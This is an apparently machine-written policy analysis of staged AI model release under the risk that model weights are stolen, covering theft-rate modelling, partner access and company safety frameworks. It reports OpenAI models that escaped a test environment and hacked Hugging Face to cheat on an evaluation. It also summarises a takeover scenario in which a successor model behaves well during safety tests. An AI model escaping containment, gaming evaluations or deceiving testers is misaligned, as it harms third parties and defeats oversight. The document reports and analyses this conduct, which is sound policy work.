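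A planner should make separate estimates of the chance that the weights are stolen and the chance that a thief then publishes them. Measures that make publication less likely, such as keeping copies away from partners who might share them, help most when much of the harm would come from people who can't steal the weights themselves.

### If the theft rate changes over time

Security models often assume that attacks occur at a constant rate, as *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) notes, but records of real attacks do not support this assumption well. *Empirical analysis and statistical modeling of attack processes based on honeypots* (2007) examined the times between attacks on decoy computers. A constant rate did not fit the data from any of the computers, and a mixture of distributions that allows for some very long gaps fitted much better. US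 Army researchers also found that detected intrusions into several large networks came in bursts, according to Design World's *Army researchers discover strong burstiness in detection of cyber intrusions*.

This evidence covers ordinary attacks, which are far more common than attempts to steal a particular model. For model weights, the rate could rise over time because patient attackers can wait for good conditions, scout the target and learn from failed attempts, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. The same paper reports that in cases the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had typically been inside for 14 days before anybody detected them. The rate could instead start high and fall if an intruder is already inside when training ends and takes the weights immediately.

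The Weibull distribution can represent either pattern. *An Extended Stochastic Model for Quantitative Security Analysis of Networked Systems* (2016) models attacks on networks with it instead of a constant rate. The chance that the weights are still safe after time t is e^(−(λt)^α), where λ sets the overall level of risk and α controls how the rate changes. The rate is constant if α is 1, rises steadily if α is 2, and falls if α is 0.5. The table applies this formula to the Mythos dates, with λ chosen so that the chance of a theft before broad release stays the same.

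| Theft rate over time | 30% chance of theft by broad release | 83% chance of theft by broad release |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (α = 2) | 53 days protected | 28 days protected |
| Constant (α = 1) | 49 days protected | 19 days protected |
| Falling (α = 0.5) | 47 days protected | 15 days protected |

The timing of a theft matters much more when a theft is likely. A falling theft rate is worse because more of the thefts happen before the first stage opens.

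The theft rate can also change suddenly. An announcement might raise it by alerting thieves to the model, and security work might lower it. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, according to a source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. If the rate for Mythos had been 0.1 until the announcement and 0.5 afterwards, about 34 days would have survived. If it had been 0.5 first and 0.1 afterwards, about 28 days would have survived. The first sequence has the higher average theft rate over the 105 days, 0.34 against 0.26, but protects more of the schedule because the weights are more likely to be safe when the first stage opens.

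Using the average rate when the true rate is uncertain causes a smaller error. Suppose a planner thinks that rates of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely. The correct method is to calculate the protected time at each rate and average the results, which gives 34 days. Putting the average rate of 0.3 into the formula gives 31 days. The error grows for long schedules, because the average of the two ceilings is 6 months, while the ceiling at 0.3 is 3.3 months.

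### If thieves do not act independently

Adding the rates to get 0.56 assumes that the groups succeed independently of one another, but several might exploit the same flaw in the developer's software within days of each other. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes the same assumption and lists such common shocks among the things its model leaves out.

If thefts cluster like this but each class's own rate is right, the totals of 87% and 60% don't change, because each class still gets the model just as quickly on average. Only the publication result changes. The first theft by anyone would come slightly later than the combined rate of 0.56 implies, but no later than the top states' own theft, so the surviving share would be between 48% and 52%.

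A bigger problem arises if one theft causes another. A state might sell a copy or lose it to another thief, or criminals might copy the state's method after it becomes known. The slower classes then have higher rates than the planner assumed. In the worst case, they all get the model when the state does, and the 87% falls to 52%. A planner who suspects such links should raise the rates for the slower classes but keep the same formula.

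### If harm does not build up evenly

The formula gives equal weight to each protected day. That is roughly right when defenders finish repairs at a steady pace, since a theft on day 40 does not undo the patches that users installed by day 39, but it is wrong for work that helps nobody until it is complete.

A single software repair that needs 59 days, the earlier estimate for writing and installing a patch, succeeds only if nobody takes the weights in the first 101 days after they exist. For the Mythos schedule, that chance is 71% at h = 0.1 and 19% at h = 0.5. The share of the planned time that survives is higher, at 78% and 31%. A rule that takes effect on the day of broad release has slightly lower chances than the repair, at 70% and 17%.

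When defenders finish at different times, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a better measure than time. If defenders finish their repairs at a rate μ, the chance that a typical defender finishes before both the theft and the broad release is:

**μ / (μ + h) × (1 − e^(−(μ + h)S))**

In the paper's example, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a one-year head start gives the defenders enough time in only 11% of cases. Even an unlimited head start would barely raise that figure, because the attackers are eight times as fast.

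The same formula works for Mythos after multiplying by e^(−ha) to allow for the internal period. Landolt and colleagues use about 63 days as the software industry's average time to fix a flaw, which is also the length of the Mythos schedule. At that speed, 63% of defenders would finish in time if there were no thefts, so the schedule would be too short for more than a third of them even then. The share that finishes in time falls to 50% at h = 0.1 and to 21% at h = 0.5. Calculating this share is useful when comparing two plans, because a longer schedule may lose more days to theft and still protect more defenders.

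The formula also covers only the time before broad release. This suits a developer that publishes its weights, because a thief then gains nothing the public doesn't have. After a hosted release such as Fable 5, however, a thief would have a version without safeguards, so a theft in the following month can still do harm. For hosted models, the planner should extend the calculation until others catch up, counting only the harm that the public version's safeguards would have prevented.

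## Choosing between staged release, immediate release and withholding

When a theft is likely before broad release, a planner has to choose between staging the release anyway, releasing the model to everyone at once, and keeping it inside the company. Stages can still help when the theft lag is shorter than the schedule, because a theft gives the model only to the thief. Most of the people who would misuse the model still have to wait, as do most of those who would use it for defence.

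After the weights are stolen, staged release is still worthwhile as long as attackers without access would do more harm with the model than ordinary defenders would prevent with it.

### Testing whether stages still pay

Suppose that broad release would add 6 units of harm a month by giving more attackers the model, and prevent 4 units by giving it to more defenders. A unit can be money, hours of disrupted service or any other measure that lets the planner compare the two. Each month of staging would then reduce net harm by 2 units.

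If somebody posts the weights on a public download site, attackers can do the 6 units of harm whatever the developer decides. The restrictions then stop only law-abiding defenders, most of whom would avoid a stolen copy. Each further month of staging loses 4 units of benefit.

A secret theft falls between these cases. The table uses the harm shares assumed in the last section. If harm is spread widely, top states cause 20% of it, and criminal groups and insiders cause 30%. If it comes mostly from states, top states cause 80%.

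| Who has the model besides vetted users | Harm staging still prevents | Defence lost | Monthly gain from staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A top state, harm spread widely | 4.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| A top state and criminal groups, harm spread widely | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| A top state, harm mostly from states | 1.2 | 4 | −2.8 |
| Everyone, through a public copy | 0 | 4 | −4 |

With these numbers, staging is worthwhile as long as the attackers it locks out would cause more than two thirds of the harm. The planner needs only the ratio of defence lost to harm avoided, although nobody has measured that either. A developer can lower the ratio by vetting more defenders. If vetting cut the defence lost from 4 units to 2, staging would be worthwhile again even after thefts by both a state and criminals.

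A developer won't know about a secret theft, so it has to plan by averaging over whether and when one might happen. Suppose a three-month staged release starts as soon as the weights exist, and most of the harm comes from states. Staging then gains an average of 1.3 units a month if top states steal the weights at a rate of 0.1 a month, but loses 0.3 at a rate of 0.5. The break-even rate is about 0.4. If harm is spread widely across actors, staging still gains 1.4 units a month at a rate of 0.5, so the developer can stage the release without knowing whether a state has the model. These averages ignore thefts by anyone other than top states.

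A public copy is easier to handle than a secret one because the developer can see it and end the schedule. If the copy appears two months into a six-month schedule, staging has gained 4 units by then, and a developer that stops there keeps them. A developer that continues to the end loses 16 units over the remaining four months and finishes 12 units worse off than if it had released the model at the start. OpenAI continued its staged release of GPT-2 after a public copy appeared, though it did so to set a precedent. A planner who expects an early public leak can still use stages if the plan allows them to end early.

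### The case for staged release

Most people who would misuse a model cannot steal it. A hobbyist with $1,000 has no realistic way to break into a company protected to SL3, but could sign up for a public model within minutes and start looking for jailbreaks. Staged release denies these people any access to the model, even if an intelligence agency is running a stolen copy.

The developer can also watch a small group of users more closely. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba were easy to miss among millions of customers, but the same traffic would be harder to hide among 200 known institutions, because the developer could ask any of them about its usage.

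Staged release also leaves a developer with more choices later. It can widen access at any time, but it can't recall published weights. It can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but doing so cuts off customers who have started to depend on it.

Landolt and colleagues model all three choices as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. They published it at a conference on game theory and AI security in October 2026. The developer moves first by setting the length of the defender's head start, during which the attacker has only the older model. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action a week.

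The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work backwards to it from the patch, and write an exploit. Each week, an attempt's chance of success depends on the model the player uses. For example, an attempt to write an exploit has a 14% chance of success each week with Opus 4.6 and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview. A finished exploit does damage every week, but less as more users install the patch.

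These probabilities determine the average length of each race, since a step with a 25% chance of being completed each week takes four weeks on average. The table gives the results for a single flaw and leaves out the option of working backwards from a patch.

| Developer's choice | Defender ships the patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
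| Staged release, with a long enough head start | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Withholding | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The attacker wins under immediate release because it has fewer steps to complete, and better models speed up both sides without changing that. The attacker also wins under withholding, when both sides have to use the older model. The defender wins only with a head start, and then by less than two weeks on average.

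In the full game with two flaws, the 24-week head start cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release and saves 3.48 units of damage. One unit is the damage an exploit does in a week when no user has the patch. Landolt and colleagues tested the result by varying the probabilities within the range that their panel of AI personas considered plausible. Some head start was best in 95% of trials for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and in at least 80% for each of three earlier steps between models. They consider the general strategy more reliable than the exact length of the head start.

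The game doesn't include theft. A theft on the first day would put the attacker back on the 7.1-week path, and the developer would still lose by waiting. Landolt and colleagues set that loss at 0.05 units a week, or 1.2 units over 24 weeks. If a theft can happen only on the first day, the head start is worth taking as long as the chance of theft is below about 66%.

That figure is a rough guide at best, because the game has only one attacker and one defender. A theft therefore gives the model to every attacker at once, which makes theft look worse for staging than it usually would be. The defender also gets the model on the first day of every staged release, so the game leaves out the ordinary defenders who have to wait. In the earlier example, it would count the 6 units but not the 4. Landolt and colleagues list differences between defenders among the extensions still to be made.

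In the economic model of Gans (2026), *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, any of the three choices can be best. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for flaws, and the bank has to pay for some or all of the harm from a breach. Staged release gives the bank a head start, so it has time to repair flaws before the attacker can begin searching. The best head start is shorter when general access to the AI model is more valuable. Better search tools make staged release the best choice in more situations, but they don't necessarily make the best head start longer.

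Gans also finds that an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, and that extra spending on defence can therefore cost more than it saves. Thieves probably have the same incentive to hurry, because they learn from the announcement of a repair programme that the model is powerful and that its value to them will fall as the repairs proceed.

### The case for immediate release

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model before a staged release is complete, while defenders have to wait. Defenders can also lack a suitable tool during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

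An AI agent system carried out the whole attack and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's staff first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

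OpenAI later acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The attackers were therefore models that OpenAI was testing, and the defenders had to use a model several months behind the best.

The case only partly supports immediate release, because the models that refused were already on general sale. Releasing a stronger hosted model with the same safeguards would not have helped. The responders needed either weights they could run themselves or an account with fewer refusals. A trusted access programme could have given them such an account if the company had been vetted beforehand. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test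 a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Safeguards affect the choice because they reduce both the harm and the benefit of a broad release. If they blocked half of the 6 units of harm and half of the 4 units of defence, staging would still be better, but by 1 unit instead of 2. If they blocked 90% of the harm and only a quarter of the defence, broad release would add 0.6 units of harm and prevent 3, so immediate release would be better by 2.4 units a month.

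Staged release would add little if a developer found every dangerous ability before release, left a margin for mistakes, built safeguards that withstood jailbreaks and monitored how people used the model. It would also add little if the model were only slightly better than those already on sale, as most new models are.

A developer that wants to skip the stages should first show that its safeguards pass a test, and that its model can do nothing dangerous that a public model can't. The Mythos-class models met neither condition, given how much their hacking ability had jumped. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said as late as November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough.

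Safeguards have little effect once the developer publishes the weights, so immediate release of an open-weight model adds close to the full 6 units from the first day. The calculation that favours immediate release applies only to hosted models.

### The gap between internal and public models

*Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, mid-2026) makes a different argument for immediate release. It recommends that a company not delay public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use of AI. The main concern is a takeover by an AI system, or by a few people who control one.

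In a simplified version of that scenario, a company uses a model internally to do AI research and build a stronger successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it is able to and has that goal. The takeover happens after release, but the first model shaped the successor's goals while the successor was still inside the company. A safety test before public release would come too late, especially if the successor could behave well during the test.

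Delay also has drawbacks. While the company keeps a strong model to itself, the public and most of government know less about what AI can do, and power concentrates among the few who have access. Outside safety researchers can't use or study the better model. The writer guesses that a limited release such as Glasswing provides only a small part of the benefits of a general release, and tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

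The post concedes that delay is probably good for preventing misuse in the near term. The writer thinks its effect is unclear over roughly one to five years and likely bad in the long term, partly because society would be less prepared for a sudden jump if the company later released a much stronger model. The writer expects public release to look better by most people's values, unless they focus narrowly on human misuse over weeks or months.

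The concession covers weeks or months, which is how long a staged release for software repair lasts. The 63-day Mythos schedule fits within it, but a schedule of a year or more would not. The two sides also count different harms. The writer thinks Mythos-level models pose little risk of a catastrophe, whereas a hospital planner would count a ransomware attack that shuts the hospital down for a week. Someone could accept the post's argument about takeover and still give software maintainers two months' notice.

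Theft adds to the argument for a small gap between private and public models. If a thief steals a model far ahead of anything on sale, the thief's targets have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. If they can already use a hosted model of the same strength, the thief gains mainly the removal of the safeguards. The post mentions theft only briefly, as one way a dangerous model could reach the public even if its developer had decided never to release it.

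### The case for withholding

Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it through an account or training another model on its answers. The second advantage may matter more. AI Futures Notes says the biggest drawback of releasing models is plausibly that they help other AI developers, who can use them for research or distillation. US agencies accuse Moonshot of copying from Fable 5, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had withheld the model.

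Withholding a model helps defenders less than staging its release does, because even vetted defenders can't use it. The weights also remain on the developer's computers, where thieves could steal them for as long as they exist. If that happens, no outside defender will have used the model to find the flaws that the thief can now exploit. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as IBTimes UK reports. For example, the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face were still in testing, and the attack didn't require anyone to steal them.

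Withholding a model, like releasing it on a long schedule, loses its purpose once others catch up. It makes the most sense when the model has a dangerous ability that defenders could not use even if they had it. AI Futures Notes suggests that biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks. But it adds that a developer can make a model refuse dangerous questions about biology without much harm to defenders, which is a reason to offer a restricted version instead of none.

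### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei described several delays at Anthropic that are relevant to this choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable and argues for slowing down instead. He wants to stop authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits and believes that companies can build it safely.

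Press reports differ on what Anthropic delayed for six weeks. CyberScoop says it was a model's public release. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says it was pretraining, the first and largest phase of building a new model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The pause in releasing some finished models seems to be a separate decision with no announced end date. Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

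Delaying training exposes no new weights to theft, because the weights do not exist yet. If Anthropic had trained the model and then held it back for six weeks, the weights would have been exposed for as long as Mythos's were before its announcement. Delaying training shortens a developer's lead over competitors by about as much as delaying release, but it gives the security team time to finish its work before there are weights to protect.

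Anthropic used the time partly for that purpose. According to Mathur, it set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, which includes security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had told prospective investors in October it was delaying pretraining for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft.

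Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had written in October that holding Mythos back from February to June probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. He was estimating his own company's sacrifice, but his estimates help explain why a developer might choose a shorter delay than the public would want. Landolt and colleagues make the same point about their game, in which the developer weighs its private losses from waiting against the benefit to defenders.

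Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied with its safety work, and it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The criticism is fair as far as verification goes. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, access similar to employees', so they might be able to confirm a future delay if their terms let them publish what they see.

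### A waiting period before training successors

Amodei also asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can control. Anthropic will begin with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Research on alignment and security is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

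This proposal comes close to what AI Futures Notes asked for, because it restricts internal use, which the post argues is where the danger lies, and leaves the company free to release the model. A developer could open the first stage to outside defenders on the day the wait begins. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then overlap with a release schedule as long as Mythos's, and other people would have the model before it helped to build its successor. The post goes further and recommends that developers release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research to the public before using them for that research.

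A thief would not have to observe the waiting period. A state that stole the weights on the first day and needed two weeks to get them running could use the model for AI research 46 to 76 days before its developer was allowed to. The waiting period would not protect the weights from theft, since they would exist either way.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give a reason to think that this advantage would be modest. In a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, they found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A thief with far fewer chips than the developer would probably gain little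 from such a small lead, unless the stolen model was a much larger step forward than usual.

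## Designing stages that add little theft risk

A developer can design the stages of a release to lower the risk of theft. The choices below are in calendar order, from the last weeks of training to the final stage. The early ones matter most, because later security improvements cannot recover weights that a thief has already copied.

### Finish the security work before training ends

Suppose a developer needs six more weeks to cut its theft rate from 0.5 to 0.1 a month. It plans to follow the Mythos timeline of 42 days of internal use and then a 63-day release schedule. If training ends now and the security work overlaps with internal use, an average of 28 days of the schedule pass before any theft. If the developer delays the end of training by six weeks to finish the security work first, the average is 49 days. The delay adds 21 days but makes everyone, including defenders, wait six more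 weeks for the model. Starting the security work six weeks earlier would give the same gain without the wait.

A developer may not know how much security a model needs until it can test the model. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it rewrote its safety policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests were too weak to show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before the studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was in doubt. A planner can do the same with security by preparing for the abilities that the training run is likely to produce, at the risk of paying for protection that the model turns out not to need.

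Secure buildings and hardware take years to put in place, but a developer can add some controls during a training run. In October 2024 Anthropic listed controls it planned for its more capable models. No employee would have permanent access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm with a hardware key. The access would be temporary, with as few permissions as possible. Researchers would use tools that never expose the weights file, and decoy weights would help detect intruders.

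### Start defensive work sooner

If the first defenders in the Mythos example started on day 14 instead of day 42, and public release stayed on day 105, the average protected time would rise from 19 to 37 days at a theft rate of 0.5 and from 49 to 75 days at 0.1.

A developer can do much of the preparation while the model is still training, including vetting partners, signing contracts and agreeing on which software to check. Before any outsider has an account, the developer's own staff can use the model to scan widely used software and report the flaws they find, as Anthropic did with open-source projects.

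The drawback of using a model early is that it is least predictable in its first weeks, as the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview showed. A developer can limit this risk by starting with tasks that a model can do in isolation. For example, a model can scan a copy of source code without an internet connection, but it needs one to test a partner's live network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated test environments for the research phase, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and safeguards against misuse once outsiders have access. Code scanning could run in the isolated environments before the model is ready for wider use.

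### Give partners hosted access instead of weights

A partner with hosted access can't lose the weights because it never has a copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes giving the weights only to selected people as unreliable. Researchers share things within their own circles, and the developer can't fully monitor whether someone passes the weights on. Selecting recipients still limits who gets the weights, but a single recipient can remove that limit by leaking them.

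Hosted access doesn't suit partners that can't send patient records or the details of a live attack to another company, or researchers who need to retrain the model to see what an attacker could turn it into. A developer can partly meet the researchers' need by offering retraining through the hosted service. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also recommends sandboxes, closed environments where researchers can work with a model without direct access to the raw weights. A partner that can't send its data out must use either a weaker open-weight model or a copy of the developer's model on its own computers, and that copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights.

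### Limit the sites and vendors

A site is any place that holds the full weights, such as a data centre, a cloud provider's servers or a partner's own machines. Suppose each extra site beyond the developer's own systems adds 0.02 a month to the theft rate. One extra site then has about a 6% chance of losing the weights during a three-month stage. With twenty extra sites, the chance that at least one loses them is about 70%.

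The partners at those sites also do useful work. Suppose the defenders who already have hosted access do 1 unit of work a month, and twenty more partners want their own copies of the weights. The five most useful partners would each add 0.08 units a month, the next five 0.03 each, and the last ten 0.01 each. The stage starts as soon as the weights exist.

| Extra sites | Theft rate per month | Average protected time | Work per month | Work done before a theft |
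|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 78 days | 1.00 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 68 days | 1.40 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 59 days | 1.55 | 3.07 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 47 days | 1.65 | 2.56 |

The last column multiplies the protected time, in months, by the work defenders do per month. With twenty sites, defenders work 65% faster than with none but finish slightly less work before a theft. Of the four options, five sites let defenders finish the most work before a theft.

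A planner can apply the same test to one partner at a time. The first extra site cuts the protected time by about 2.8%, so a partner has to add about 3% to the total work to justify its copy. Hosted access adds no sites, so it doesn't shorten the protected time. If all twenty partners used hosted access and got only half as much done, the total would be 3.43, which is better than any row in the table.

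The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If each site added 0.005 a month instead of 0.02, either ten or twenty sites would be much better than none. The calculation also treats work done after a theft as worthless, which overstates the loss when the thief is a single state. It understates the loss if partners' copies tend to end up on public download sites, as LLaMA and the Mistral model did, because everyone can then use them.

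Each cloud provider also counts as a site, so a developer that serves a model through three of them relies on three companies' staff and security. Using only one makes outages more serious and may exclude customers tied to another provider, but a developer can accept these drawbacks for a few months. Contractors may have access to a model without holding a copy of the weights. A Discord group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, so a developer should vet vendors as carefully as users and set an end date for each vendor's access.

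### Widen permitted use before the audience

A developer can widen a stage by letting the same users do more or by adding users. To let the same users do more, it adjusts classifiers and account settings, which creates no new copies of the weights. Adding many users may require more computing capacity, and with it more sites, vendors and support staff.

The developer of a hacking model might first let vetted defenders use it only to search their own code for flaws. The same defenders could then use it to write exploits that confirm the flaws are real, and later run it for hours as an agent. Organisations that join afterwards would also start with searching only. The developer would learn what normal use looks like among a few known users before it had to spot abnormal use among many. It could also withdraw a permitted use without closing anyone's account.

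This order has drawbacks. An account that allows exploit writing is more useful to a hijacker than one that only finds flaws, so the small group needs stronger login checks as its permissions grow. Defenders outside the group also wait longer for access, and distribution was already the weakest part of Project Glasswing. If the developer can serve more users from the same data centre, adding them hardly changes the theft rate, and the only remaining reason to keep them out is the risk of misuse. In that case it makes sense to add users early and restrict what they can do, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 to the public with more safeguards than Mythos 5.

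### Set exit tests and a latest date

Deadlines can reduce the quality of safety work. Anthropic once required a full evaluation of its models every three months, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company found that teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months.

Recent delays have depended more on tests. After OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, its vice-president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Amodei said in November that he could extend Anthropic's six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop). Anthropic can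 therefore extend the delay based on evidence, but outsiders can't check whether the company is "satisfied".

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains a better example. The company aimed, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It compared an automated system with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it. For a release stage, someone outside the company should do the scoring.

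An exit test for theft risk could require that an outside team has tried for four weeks to copy the weights and failed, that the developer has accounted for every copy, and that every vendor whose work has ended has lost its access.

Each stage also needs a latest end date, since the restriction loses its purpose once others catch up. If a developer fails the security test before that date, it should hold the stage where it is, delete spare copies of the weights, and stop any work that needs those copies until it passes, because the weights can still be stolen while it waits.

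### How company frameworks connect security to release

Three leading developers have published frameworks that link a model's abilities to the protection it needs. A planner should check whether a framework covers the ability the stages are meant to hold back, and whether it applies before release.

| Framework | Abilities that trigger it | Security required | During internal use | If security falls short |
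|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated AI research | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard; about SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry | Reports on some internal models | Report the gap; delay required only in narrow cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Controls matched to the level; no RAND level | Yes, at Critical | Hold back release; at Critical, stop development work |
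| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research | SL2 for most; SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Large-scale internal use, for AI research abilities | Release waits for internal approval |

Hacking ability led Anthropic to stage the release of Mythos Preview, but it would not trigger stricter security by itself because it is not on Anthropic's list of abilities that do. Anthropic thinks the industry needs security roughly at SL4 for models that could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons or could automate AI research, but it does not promise to reach that level alone.

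Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter about unfinished security. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model past a threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. The word "store" extended the rule to weights that nobody outside the company had used yet, and a staged release needs such a rule. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The company now commits to delay only in certain cases involving a model that can automate AI research, mainly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it has a significant lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the change ended the promise to stop developing a dangerous model whatever competitors do.

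Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In another post, thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a writer who helped the research organisation METR develop such policies in 2023, explains that one aim was to make protection a condition of training so that companies would work on it urgently. Anthropic now uses public goals instead, which put less pressure on a company that is running late.

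Anthropic has nevertheless done more than its policy clearly requires by delaying pretraining this autumn, partly to protect its weights. It may also have reached one of the policy's triggers. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that the company activated part of the policy in November.

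Even the older policy did not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned in May 2025 that the danger from biological weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause. That argument holds for a stage that keeps a model from the public, but not for a repair stage, which a single secret theft can defeat.

OpenAI's framework fits staged release better, because hacking is one of its triggers and the strictest level applies during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI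 paused work on Astra on 7 August until it met stricter controls, including isolated networks and continuous security testing. OpenAI acted before release, but only after a capable version of Astra existed, so the weights had already spent time under protection that the company then judged too weak.

OpenAI is trying to move these checks earlier. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework and building security into earlier parts of development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a late phase of training that rewards a model for good results. On 30 November the company called on all leading developers to prove that their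 safeguards, starting with monitoring, work before they cross each new capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Monitoring cannot show a developer what a stolen copy of its model does, so a planner would need to add a separate test of weight security.

Google DeepMind was the only one of the three to attach a RAND level to each ability, but for hacking it recommended only SL2, which does not cover insiders or organised criminal groups. It also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. None of the three therefore makes partners or governments an unconditional promise about security, and anyone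 relying on a schedule should ask for the release plan to state the security conditions.

### Publishing open weights in stages

A developer that offers hosted access before publishing the weights already plans to give up control of them, so a theft makes that happen sooner. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights for download. At a theft rate of 0.5 a month, ignoring any time before the hosted trial, the chance of theft during those eleven days is 17%, and the trial would be about one day shorter on average.

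Theft also prevents the developer from keeping the model private if the trial reveals a reason not to publish it. If the chance of finding such a reason is 5% and the chance that a thief gets the weights first is 17%, both would happen in fewer than one release in a hundred. Both chances would be larger in a longer trial of a more dangerous model, and the developer should then protect the weights as if it never meant to publish them.

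The trial should measure what the model can do without its safeguards, since some users will train them away. Özcan and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often fail to detect this. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering or have "unlearned" dangerous knowledge, but these methods are at an early stage. The developer should therefore remove the model's refusals itself during the trial and decide whether it could accept the public having the resulting model.

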